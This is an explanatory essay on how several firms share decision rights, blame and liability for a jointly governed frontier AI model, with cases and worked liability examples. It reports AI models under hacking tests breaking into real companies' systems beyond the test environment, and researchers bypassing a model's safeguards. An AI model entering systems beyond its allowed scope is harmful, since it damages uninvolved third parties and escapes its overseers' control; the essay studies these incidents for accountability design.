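# Accountability and incentives when several firms jointly govern a frontier AI model

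## What firms share when they govern a model together

Under joint governance of a frontier AI model, two or more independent firms share decisions about the model or bind themselves to common rules for frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Normally one company trains such a model, decides when to release it and can switch it off, but since 2023 groups of firms have tried other arrangements. Some pool data and computing power for one model, and some set up a company to build it. Others work with a model that another firm controls, or meet in an industry body to develop common safety practices for models they build separately.

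A firm can contribute money, engineers, data or chips to a model without having any say over the result. To have a say, it needs a decision right, meaning the recognised power to take or block a given decision. For a frontier model, six decisions matter most: how to train it, whether and in what form to release it, who gets access, which safeguards it carries, how to respond when something goes wrong, and whether to withdraw it from use. The firms in the four real arrangements below share a good deal of data, money and know-how but, judging by what they have published, very few decision rights.

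Developers train a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of chips. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training uses smaller, carefully chosen datasets and feedback to teach the model to answer questions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A firm that keeps the weights on its own servers can turn a customer away, change a filter or close the service. If it publishes them, it gives up most of that power, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

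### Building one model together

The most literal form of joint governance is joint development, where several firms contribute to a single model. NVIDIA (2026) announced one such arrangement, the Nemotron Coalition, on 16 March 2026. Its first eight members are Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. The first project is a base model that NVIDIA and Mistral AI develop together on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud service. NVIDIA plans to make that model open source and to build its next family of models, Nemotron 4, on it.

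The other members contribute mostly after the base model exists, providing data, evaluations and expertise for post-training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, brings evaluation datasets and performance requirements from real use. LangChain promises an agent harness, the software that lets a model call tools and work through a long task. Black Forest Labs brings experience with image and video models, and Sarvam brings work on language and voice. NVIDIA is vaguer about some contributions, such as the "data collaboration" it expects from Thinking Machines Lab. It also writes in one passage that members "will contribute" and in another that they "may contribute", so it is unclear how firm these commitments are. Meanwhile, all of these members continue to build their own models and platforms.

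NVIDIA published almost nothing about who makes decisions in the coalition. The announcement contains no rules on how members vote, divide liability or leave. The only passage that assigns a decision right is the legal text at the bottom, under which the development, release and timing of features in NVIDIA's products remain "at the sole discretion of NVIDIA". Companies attach similar wording to most product announcements, so it is weak evidence about the coalition's internal rules. It also covers NVIDIA's products, and it is unclear whether these include the base model that Mistral AI helps to build.

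On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that Nemotron 4 Super would be the first model of the new family, due in early 2027, and that cybersecurity firms had joined the coalition. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, Jon Martindale lists Baseten, H Company, Mistral, NAVER, Nous Research and Perplexity among the partners in building it, but doubts that this makes them co-authors. He thinks NVIDIA is building momentum for open models, whose success would keep its hardware and CUDA software at the centre of the industry. This view seems too dismissive of Mistral AI, which NVIDIA named in March as co-developer of the base model, but it fits the public record on the other members fairly well.

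### Owning the company that builds the model

Firms can instead found a company to build the model. The founders then hold shares in the developer and influence the model indirectly, through the people who run the company. The clearest case is in Japan, where SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony Group and Honda had by 12 April 2026 taken the lead in founding a company to develop Japanese AI, each with a stake of more than 10 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. The company's original name translates as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. It is now called Noetra, as confirmed by *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, a list of selected bodies from NEDO, the state technology-funding agency.

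By July, Noetra and its four founders had reported investments from 44 companies and organisations. Major participants include Nippon Steel, MUFG Bank, the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo and the AI developer Sakana AI. Noetra aims to build a "multimodal" model, one that handles text, images, video and audio together, as a foundation for robots and other machines. The firms announced plans for a reasoning model from the fiscal year ending in March 2027, a model covering all four kinds of data by fiscal 2028, and one that captures physical properties of real spaces by fiscal 2030. It remains unclear whether any of these models will reach the frontier.

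Each founder contributes what it is good at. SoftBank offers AI infrastructure, and NEC offers its experience in building models from scratch. DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China*, drawing on Nikkei Asia, reports that SoftBank and NEC lead the development, while Honda supplies input from its factory floors and expects to be an early user in autonomous vehicles. Sony is interested in robotics and gaming hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026), and Sony itself mentions semiconductors. Founders, investors and research bodies lend much of the technical staff. Preferred Networks (2026), a Tokyo AI company that is lending staff, announced in June that it was investing in Noetra and joining the model project, which makes it both a part-owner and a supplier.

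It is hard to tell how much control comes with the shares, because the exact stakes and any shareholders' agreement are not public. "More than 10 per cent each" could mean four roughly equal stakes or one of nearly 70 per cent. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* describes the company as a new SoftBank unit, and Asia Times reported that the company's president, Hironobu Tamba, is also a senior executive officer at SoftBank Corp. This suggests that SoftBank is the leading founder, but it does not establish that SoftBank can outvote the others.

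The shareholders may not own the model at all. Japan's industry ministry put 387.3 billion yen into the project, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, and the money comes with conditions. NEDO announced in its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), that it intended to hold the intellectual property from model development. That departs from Japan's version of the American Bayh-Dole rule, which usually lets a contractor keep what it invents with public money. NEDO's reason is that the model should serve a wide range of Japanese businesses as social infrastructure, not be one firm's exclusive business. The usual rule still applies to a separate track of exploratory research, which GENIAC (2026), a programme of the industry ministry, assigns to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology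 (AIST). The call describes the contract NEDO meant to sign, but the signed terms are not public.

The agency and the ministry have other controls over the project. Under NEDO's basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, a governing board convened by the ministry shapes the targets, and a committee of outside experts evaluates the model every year and judges whether the work should continue. The project runs to March 2031, but the first contract runs only to March 2028. NEDO therefore has to decide whether to extend it before Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 NVIDIA Rubin chips starts operating, which is due to happen in June 2028. NEDO's summary of the selected project, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, says the weights will be distributed within Japan during the project, under some form of managed release. A founder of Noetra may therefore own part of the company,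 lend it engineers and be among its first customers, but still depend on a public agency for the right to exploit the result.

### Using a model that another firm controls

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, partners use the model but Anthropic makes the decisions. In early April 2026, the company announced that roughly 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so they could search their own code before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications.

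The partners exchange methods with one another, work with third parties to sort the model's findings, and write and install the repairs. These are decisions about their own software, and Anthropic still makes the decisions about the model. It sets the security requirements that each organisation must meet before it gets access, selects the sectors and plans the next expansion. It also decides on general release, which it is delaying until there are safeguards against misuse that, to its knowledge, no developer has yet built. Anthropic worked with the first partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government before it enlarged the project, so they could give their views, but nothing in the announcement suggests that any of them had a vote on the decision.

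On a strict reading of the definition, Glasswing is not joint governance. It still belongs in the comparison because Anthropic calls the programme's some 200 organisations partners, and readers could easily assume that they share control. Anthropic's own control is also limited, since a state can have the power to withdraw a model even when no other firm does. According to an Anthropic notice, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

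### Common rules for separate models

In the last form, each firm keeps its own model. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for frontier developers. The joint founding statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, commits the forum to safety research, identifying best practices, exchanging knowledge with governments and academics, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For its first year, the founders promised a public library of evaluations and benchmarks, and secure channels for companies and governments to tell each other about risks.

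Membership is open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to their safety and are willing to take part in joint work. The founders defined frontier models more narrowly than most people do, as models that surpass the most advanced existing models in capability. Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, though the intention is clear enough. The founders also planned an advisory board, a charter, funding and an executive board.

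The executive board was to lead the Forum's own work. The founding statement does not give it power to delay a member's release or shut down a member's model, and the founders did not say who judges whether a commitment is strong or what happens when it weakens. The Forum is therefore a weak form of joint governance, since its members agreed to look for common practices but not to be bound by common rules. (The discussion of checks and penalties covers a planned standards authority for the industry.) As the founders described it, membership gives no company power over another's model, although members may still depend on one another under separate contracts, such as those for cloud computing.

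### Who holds which decision

The table below shows who holds each of the six decision rights in the four cases. It is based on the announcements by NVIDIA, Noetra, Anthropic and Google and on NEDO's project documents. "Not public" means that none of these documents assigns the right to anyone. Withdrawal means taking the model out of use. It does not cover a firm leaving the group, and none of the four announcements gives terms for that.

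| Decision right | Nemotron Coalition | Noetra | Project Glasswing | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | NVIDIA and Mistral AI develop the base model, and members contribute to post-training. Final say: not public | Noetra trains. The ministry's board shapes targets, and a yearly review can end the work | Anthropic | Each member, for its own model |
| Release | NVIDIA for its own products. For the shared base model: not public | NEDO is to hold the intellectual property and Noetra is to supply the model. Final say: not public | Anthropic | Each member |
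| Access | Anyone, once the model is open. Before that: not public | Developers and users in Japan. Who approves them: not public | Anthropic, subject to its security requirements | Each member |
| Safeguards | Not public | Not public | Anthropic | Each member. The Forum identifies good practice |
| Incident response | Not public | Not public | Partners repair their own software. For misuse of the model: not public | Each member. The Forum offers channels for sharing information |
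| Withdrawal | Not public before release. Afterwards nobody can recall the copies | NEDO can stop development. For weights already released: not public | Anthropic. Terms for removing a partner: not public | Each member |

Most of the gaps are in the first two columns, where several firms work on the same model. Glasswing and the Forum are easy to fill in because a single firm holds nearly every right over each model. Safeguards and incident response are blank for both pooled projects. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced a Model Risk Bench, with contributions from Microsoft and others, to help businesses assess a model's risks, but a testing tool doesn't establish which coalition member can insist on a fix.

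Some of this has an innocent explanation. Nemotron 4 Super is not out yet, Noetra is at an early stage, and firms often settle such points in contracts that they have no reason to publish. The members of the Nemotron Coalition may know who can hold back a release, but a customer, an insurer or someone the model harms has no way to find out.

When partners release a model openly, the allocation of rights matters earlier, because the decision to publish settles most questions about access and withdrawal. A member that wants a say in those questions must have it before publication, whereas partners in a hosted model can keep debating them for as long as the model is in service.

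### Three firms and one model

Real cases are too secret or too new to show how these questions play out in law and economics, so a simplified example helps. Suppose three independent firms produce one frontier model. Firm A supplies the computing power and the base model. Firm B supplies specialised data and does the post-training. Firm C hosts the model and sells access to customers.

A and B roughly correspond to NVIDIA and the data-contributing members of the Nemotron Coalition. C has no exact counterpart there, because the coalition's model will be open and anyone will be able to host it. In the example, the weights stay closed so that the firms still have something to govern after release.

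The same three firms could organise themselves in any of the four ways. They could sign a development contract and remain separate. They could found a company, take shares in it and second their engineers to it. Firm A could keep the model and admit B and C as users on its own terms, which would leave B and C little to govern. Or each firm could build its own model and agree with the others on common safety tests. Unless otherwise stated, the example uses the development contract, since it leaves the most to negotiate.

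Each firm has different information about the model, and none has all of it. A knows what went into pre-training and what the base model could do before it was trained to refuse requests. B knows which requests it trained the model to refuse and how well that worked in testing. C sees what customers actually ask for, and only C can close an account or stop the service within minutes. If C notices customers getting around a refusal, B probably has to retrain the model, and A may have to pay for the computing time.

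The firms' practical power also shifts as the work proceeds. A can stop the project by withholding the base model, but once C has the finished weights, A has only the influence the contract gives it. For example, A might want another month of safety tests after C has promised customers a launch date. C has to wait if the contract gives A a veto over release, but if the contract doesn't cover release decisions, C will probably launch because it has the weights and the servers.

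Suppose the launch goes ahead and a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's computer network. A built the capability, B's refusals failed, and C took the customer's money. Who answers for the harm? Suppose instead that the model earns a lot of money, which none of the three could have earned alone. How is the credit divided among them? And which firms will stay once one of them realizes it could now do better by itself or with a rival of the other two?

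## Assigning responsibility for shared decisions

After a break-in like the one at the hospital, each of the three firms can blame the other two. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute to an outcome and nobody controls it alone. Writing about governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he preferred to judge each official separately, by what that person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because superiors often know or decide little about what happens below them. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that doesn't separate the people who pushed for a decision from those who fought it. He gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

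*The Problem of Many Hands* (2012), by the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel, Fahlquist and colleagues, later defined the problem more exactly, as one where a group is responsible for a harm but none of its members is. They blame a member only if it is capable of acting responsibly, contributed to the harm, could have foreseen it, acted freely and did something wrong. A responsibility gap arises when every member fails at least one of these conditions, even if they fail different ones.

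Such a gap could easily arise among the three firms. Suppose A knows the base model is good at breaking into networks but assumes B has trained it to refuse. B knows the refusals sometimes fail in long sessions but assumes C watches for suspicious customers. C sees some odd accounts but assumes the refusals hold. Each assumption is reasonable given what that firm knows, but together the firms know enough to predict a break-in. If B tells the others about the weak refusals before launch, none of them can plead ignorance. Sharing information about a flaw therefore helps prevent harm but also creates responsibility, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to discourage it.

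People also use "responsible" to mean at least four things. A firm may have caused the harm, in that its work contributed to it. It may be to blame, because it did something wrong. It may be answerable, in that it owes someone an explanation of its decision. And it may have to repair the damage, by fixing the model or helping the victim. A firm is often responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A caused the hospital break-in only in the sense that the attack needed A's base model, and A may have done nothing wrong. C may have to shut the customer out, because nobody else can, even if the fault was entirely B's. Neelke Doorn, in *Responsibility Ascriptions in Technology Development and Engineering* (2012), separates three purposes for assigning responsibility: to treat the contributors as they deserve, to protect the victims' rights, and to prevent the next accident. Much of the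 disagreement over which firm is "really" responsible comes from confusing these purposes.

### One release, four rules

Suppose B reports the weak refusals to A and C before the launch. A wants to wait four weeks while B retrains the model, but B and C outvote A. The launch goes ahead, and a customer uses the known flaw to get into the hospital's network.

The figures in this example are invented. The firms put the chance of a serious attack at 5 per cent and the damage at $100 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. A four-week delay would cost $8 million in sales. Firm A could retrain the base model to remove the dangerous skill for $20 million. Firm B could strengthen the model's refusals for $3 million, but this would require the four-week delay. Firm C could spend $500,000 to cap session length until B's repair is ready. A receives half of the revenue, B a fifth and C the rest.

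| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | One third | One third | One third |
| Control, by voting power before the vote | One third | One third | One third |
| Control, by votes cast for release | None | Half | Half |
| Benefit, by share of revenue | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Prevention at least cost | None | None | All |

Equal shares are simple, and no firm can reduce its share by staying ignorant or missing the meeting. There is also a fair argument for assigning A some responsibility, because it agreed to majority rule and expected to profit from it. But A would bear as much as each of the two firms that ignored its warning, so it would have little reason to warn them next time. The shares also depend on how one counts firms. If B split itself into two subsidiaries, A's share would fall from a third to a quarter even though nothing else had changed.

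Assigning responsibility by control best fits most people's sense of blame, as long as control is measured by the votes the firms actually cast. Measuring it by voting power before the vote gives the same result as equal shares, since any two of the three firms can decide. Counting the votes cast assigns all the responsibility to B and C, which looks right for the release. But if a losing vote gives full protection, a cautious firm can object to every release, knowing that it will lose, and still collect its half of the revenue while avoiding all responsibility. A's objection should count only if A made it before the vote and said what was wrong and what would fix it.

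Dividing responsibility by benefit puts half of it on the firm that wanted to wait. This is a perverse way to assign blame, but it makes more sense for repair, because a firm that earns from a risky product then has a reason to pay for making it safer. It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each firm gained from launching four weeks early, though calculating that would take a lot of accounting work. The firms could also set aside the first month's revenue until B finishes the repair, so that neither gains much from launching early.

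In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of assigning responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Here that firm is C, which could have capped session length. Delay would have cost $8 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so B and C had a case for refusing it. Their mistake was to launch without the cheap session cap, which A could also have proposed. The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate the costs and the danger beforehand, and the firms that want to launch will usually supply the estimates. The rule can also assign responsibility to a firm that did nothing wrong. If A had owned the cheapest fix, A would be held fully responsible even though it had lost the vote.

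No single rule works for every meaning of responsibility. Blame should depend on how each firm voted and what it knew. The duty to prevent and repair harm should go to the firm that can do it at the lowest cost, and the contract should name that firm before the launch. These rules don't settle who compensates the hospital, which depends on the law as well as the contract.

### How votes and vetoes change who must answer

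In the two-to-one vote, both yes votes were decisive, because the launch would not have happened if either B or C had switched sides. If A had also voted yes, the vote would have been three to nil, and no firm could have stopped the release by switching alone. Each could then truthfully claim that its vote made no difference, although all three had approved a model with a known flaw.

In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Richard Wright proposed that an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. When three firms vote for a release that needs only two votes, any two of those votes are enough, and both votes in each pair are necessary. By this test, all three firms helped cause the release, and none can excuse itself by arguing that it would have passed without its vote.

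A veto more directly removes a firm's excuse that the others outvoted it. If any of the three firms can block a release, every release needs all three approvals, and each firm has to explain its own. If firm A objects but gives way under pressure, it has still approved the launch. Firm A also has to answer for any delay it causes. Suppose it blocks a model that finds weaknesses in hospital software, and an attacker exploits one of those weaknesses during the delay. Firm A would have to explain its veto, whereas under majority rule at least two firms would have shared responsibility for the delay.

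B and C may become careless because they expect A to catch anything serious. A firm that asks for a release should therefore remain accountable for the request, even when another firm could have blocked it. The firms could also choose a veto that expires. A could hold a release for 30 days, after which two votes would be enough to approve it. A would answer for those 30 days, and the firms that voted to go ahead would answer for what happened afterward. This seems a sensible compromise for flaws that the firms can fix in weeks, but it would do little about a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix.

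### Keeping a record of the decision

None of this helps if nobody can establish a year later who knew what. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a decision register for frontier laboratories. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the laboratory records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the laboratory can still stop or undo the action. It adds the outcome afterwards. The register has to cover decisions made well before release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because those choices may settle the release decision before release day.

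Every decision has a named owner who is senior enough to answer for it. The record includes any warning the owner overrides. An independent supervisor reads the full record, while the public gets a summary with the owner's name, whether anyone objected and how things turned out. Only the supervisor sees the objectors' names, so that a junior engineer can object without being punished for it. A serious failure leads to a public review, which is supposed to judge how the owner made the decision, not the owner's luck. Otherwise managers would avoid hard decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

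Rosenbacke and colleagues designed this for a single organisation, so it needs some changes when several firms decide together. They insist that the owner be a person, not a committee, but B and C outvoted A in what was effectively a committee. The simplest solution is probably to have one accountable executive at each firm, plus one person who signs the release order. Firms also need less anonymity than engineers do. A's vote against release should be public, but the identity of the A employee who found the problem can stay confidential. Each firm should also keep its own copy of the register, so that no firm can change it without the others being able to tell.

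The firms should record their reasons along with their votes, because a majority can agree that each condition for release is met while a different majority opposes the release. Suppose the contract allows a release only if both the model's refusals and its monitoring are good enough. Firm A trusts only the refusals, firm B trusts only the monitoring, and firm C trusts both. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the model is released. A direct vote on release would fail, because A and B would oppose it. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this kind of conflict in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). A register that contained only "released, all conditions met" would omit that two of the three firms thought the model unready, and that whoever chose the voting procedure decided the outcome.

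The register remains a proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues report no trial of it, and they concede that the governance theories they cite do not show that it will work. They support it mainly with fifty older mechanisms, from referees to flight recorders, which make the idea plausible but offer little evidence of how rival AI firms would use it. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, a commercial interest that they disclose. They also say that a register only makes a firm explain itself, and that the name is "decoration" if nothing can follow from a bad explanation.

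The named owner also needs to be able to do something about the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government published in August, sorts deployments of AI agents by how much common governance they have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can correct the whole system alone. Open environments have no central authority. For each risk it examines, the report identifies who is in a position to act.

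The three firms are in a similar position to the members of a federated system, so their register should list who can act on each known flaw. For the weak refusals, that would be B and C. The comparison is limited because Reid and colleagues study failures between interacting agents, not firms that share one model, and they leave out cases where the people in charge break the agreed rules. Their framework synthesizes existing research and draws on conversations with industry, but they did not test federated governance in practice.

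### Reporting a failure that passes through several firms

In 2026, Irregular, a contractor that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, ran evaluations for Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A mistake in the set-up gave models access to the internet, and some of them entered the systems of real companies. The developers were Irregular's customers and did not govern a model jointly with it, but responsibility was divided much as it would be under joint governance. The developers supplied the models and commissioned the tests, and Irregular built the test environment. The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to any of this.

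Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents at three organisations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the review, and neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed the incidents before then. Anthropic told Irregular and those companies on 27 July and published its findings three days later. It attributed the internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

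Meta was blunter about the cause, blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta confirmed the breach after *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported it from unnamed sources in early August. It also promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

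Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said nothing in public until September, and confirmed the incidents only after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google did notify the authorities and make sure that the three companies knew. Google said it made no announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped by itself in each case, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Stopping reflects well on Gemini, but it is a weak reason for Google's silence, because the fault lay in a test environment that several other developers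 were using.

Irregular accepted part of the blame. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it attributes the main incident to "human oversight" because its engineers invented a company name for the test without noticing that it matched a real domain. It also says the real site lacked several common security practices, but this is true of many victims and doesn't excuse anyone. Irregular disabled the evaluation, reviewed the logs, made sure the affected parties knew, and promised more manual review and clearer written agreements with customers about how each test is set up. Google says it worked with Irregular on the changes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Most of the published fixes are therefore Irregular's. There is no public information about what the affected companies had to repair or who paid for it.

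Alan Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, noticed that Irregular's assurance of "no evidence" of breached systems covered only its customers, and thought it probably true but possibly misleading. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security criticised the developers. She told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long they took to detect the behaviour, and that nobody had been monitoring the models in real time.

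If responsibility falls on whoever could most easily have prevented the incidents, Irregular bears the most, since it could have rechecked the name or blocked internet access. But the developers chose the contractor and had a duty to monitor their own models. Irregular objects that monitoring is hard because hacking tests are full of suspicious activity by design and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That is a fair point about live monitoring, but Anthropic found its three cases within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, so anyone who reviewed the logs could have found the evidence.

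Irregular also waited to publish until its customers had commented, "out of respect for their respective processes". Such courtesy is understandable between business partners, but a duty to report should override it. In the three-firm contract, the reporting period should start when any one firm learns of a serious incident, and each firm should be free to warn victims without asking the other two, so that the slowest or most embarrassed firm cannot delay the others.

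### Power to withdraw the model

Some failures need a response before the firms can vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a good stopping rule to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. In the three-firm example, A or B could order a pause and C would have to carry it out at once. A firm could misuse this power to hurt a partner or win a better deal, so a pause should require a written reason and expire after a few days unless a second firm, or someone outside the group, extends it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar limit for the outside supervisor they want each laboratory to have. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

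In June 2026, an outside authority, the US government, used a power of this kind without any such procedure. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

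Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon takes part in Glasswing and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It had no publicly known veto over the release, but its findings reached the government, which did have one in practice. The published accounts do not explain how the report got there.

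Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. It complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same software flaws. These results deserve some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, although it reports that government researchers also judged the safeguards very strong.

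Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June in a letter reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

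The problem of many hands remained after the order. The government decided that foreigners must lose access, and American customers lost it too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. Each side could blame the other for cutting off the Americans. Foreign partners in Glasswing, which had no say in either decision, were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the first American organisations had it back. Anthropic remained answerable for the safeguards, but only the government could explain why a narrow bypass justified a worldwide shutdown, and it gave no detailed reasons in its letter to Anthropic.

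Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could find the technique. The draft covers severity but not who may order a withdrawal. If the three firms adopted something like it, they would still have to specify in writing the score at which A or B may stop the service, and who must sign before C restarts it.

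## Who pays when a jointly governed model causes harm

Even a good stopping rule will sometimes take effect too late to prevent harm, and then somebody has to compensate the victims. Suppose a customer of the three firms uses their model to shut down hospitals in several countries, causing $10 billion in damage. A court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to firm A, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to C. A and C are rich, but B is a start-up that can pay only $0.5 billion, including its insurance.

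### Dividing a $10 billion loss

Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victims only its own share of the damage. A pays $5 billion and C pays $2 billion. B owes $3 billion but pays $0.5 billion, so the victims recover $7.5 billion and bear the other $2.5 billion.

Under joint and several liability, the victims may recover the whole $10 billion from any one wrongdoer, and they will usually pursue whoever has the most money. A firm that pays more than its share can then claim partial repayment, called contribution, from the others. But B can't pay $2.5 billion of its share, so A and C must absorb that amount. If they split it in proportion to their fault, 5 to 2, A pays about $6.79 billion in total and C about $2.71 billion.

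| Rule (amounts in $ billion) | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | 6.79 | 0.50 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Joint and several, equal contribution | 4.75 | 0.50 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Joint and several, no contribution, victims sue only C | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

How much C pays depends heavily on the rules for contribution. With equal shares, C pays as much as A despite having less than half of A's fault. C could even have to pay all the damages if it has no right to contribution from the other firms. Harry Zavos defended a split by fault under California law and argued that a victim who was partly at fault should also bear part of an insolvent firm's share.

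The usual justification for making C pay for B is that the harm is indivisible. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, gives the example of two hunters who both shoot the same person, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither hunter can point to a part of the harm that belongs to the other. If one had hit an arm and the other a leg, each could pay for the injury they caused. The hospital attack is closer to the first case, since it needed A's capabilities, B's weak refusals and C's servers, and nobody can say which patients each firm harmed.

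### What the rules do to the firms' care

How liability affects the firms' care depends on whether they must be at fault to be liable. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful.

Suppose firms A and C can each spend $35 million on a precaution. The expected damage is $100 million if neither does, $60 million if one does and $20 million if both do. The total cost, including precautions, is lowest when both firms take the precaution, at $90 million. Under negligence with joint and several liability, both will take it. If only A does, C is the only negligent firm and owes the whole $60 million, so C would rather spend the $35 million. If neither does, at least one firm bears $50 million or more, and that firm would also rather spend $35 million.

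This argument holds however the court divides damages between two negligent firms. It is the best-known result of *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner 1980), which defended the old rule of no contribution on the ground that it deters negligence just as well. The argument fails under several liability, because C owes only its own half of the $60 million even if A is careful. C then saves $5 million by skipping the precaution, and the victims' expected damage triples.

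Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, showed that the result of Landes and Posner holds when the firms and the court have equally good information but fails when the firms know more. A rule of contribution can then do better, because the court can adjust each firm's share to how careful it was. The second case seems more realistic for a frontier model, since its developers see the test results before launch and the court reconstructs them years later. That favours contribution by fault, though the paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the firms are risk-neutral.

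Strict liability weakens incentives under either rule, even when every firm can pay. If C will bear 20 per cent of any damage, a $35 million precaution that prevents $40 million of expected damage saves C only $8 million, so C won't take it. Moral hazard in teams is the same problem with shared revenue instead of shared damages. The problem gets worse when the precautions are substitutes because, according to Guttel, each firm is then tempted to rely on the others' care. A's retraining, B's refusals and C's session caps are partly substitutes, because any one of them might have stopped the attack.

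When one firm can't pay for the harm it causes, the liability rule affects how careful the other firm is. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, model two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where one firm has no money and therefore no reason to limit its dumping. Under joint and several liability, a rich second firm becomes very careful because it will pay for both firms' waste. Under several liability, it is less careful. But if the second firm has only moderate assets, joint and several liability can make its potential bill so large that it stops being careful too, since it would lose everything anyway. They call this a "domino" effect.

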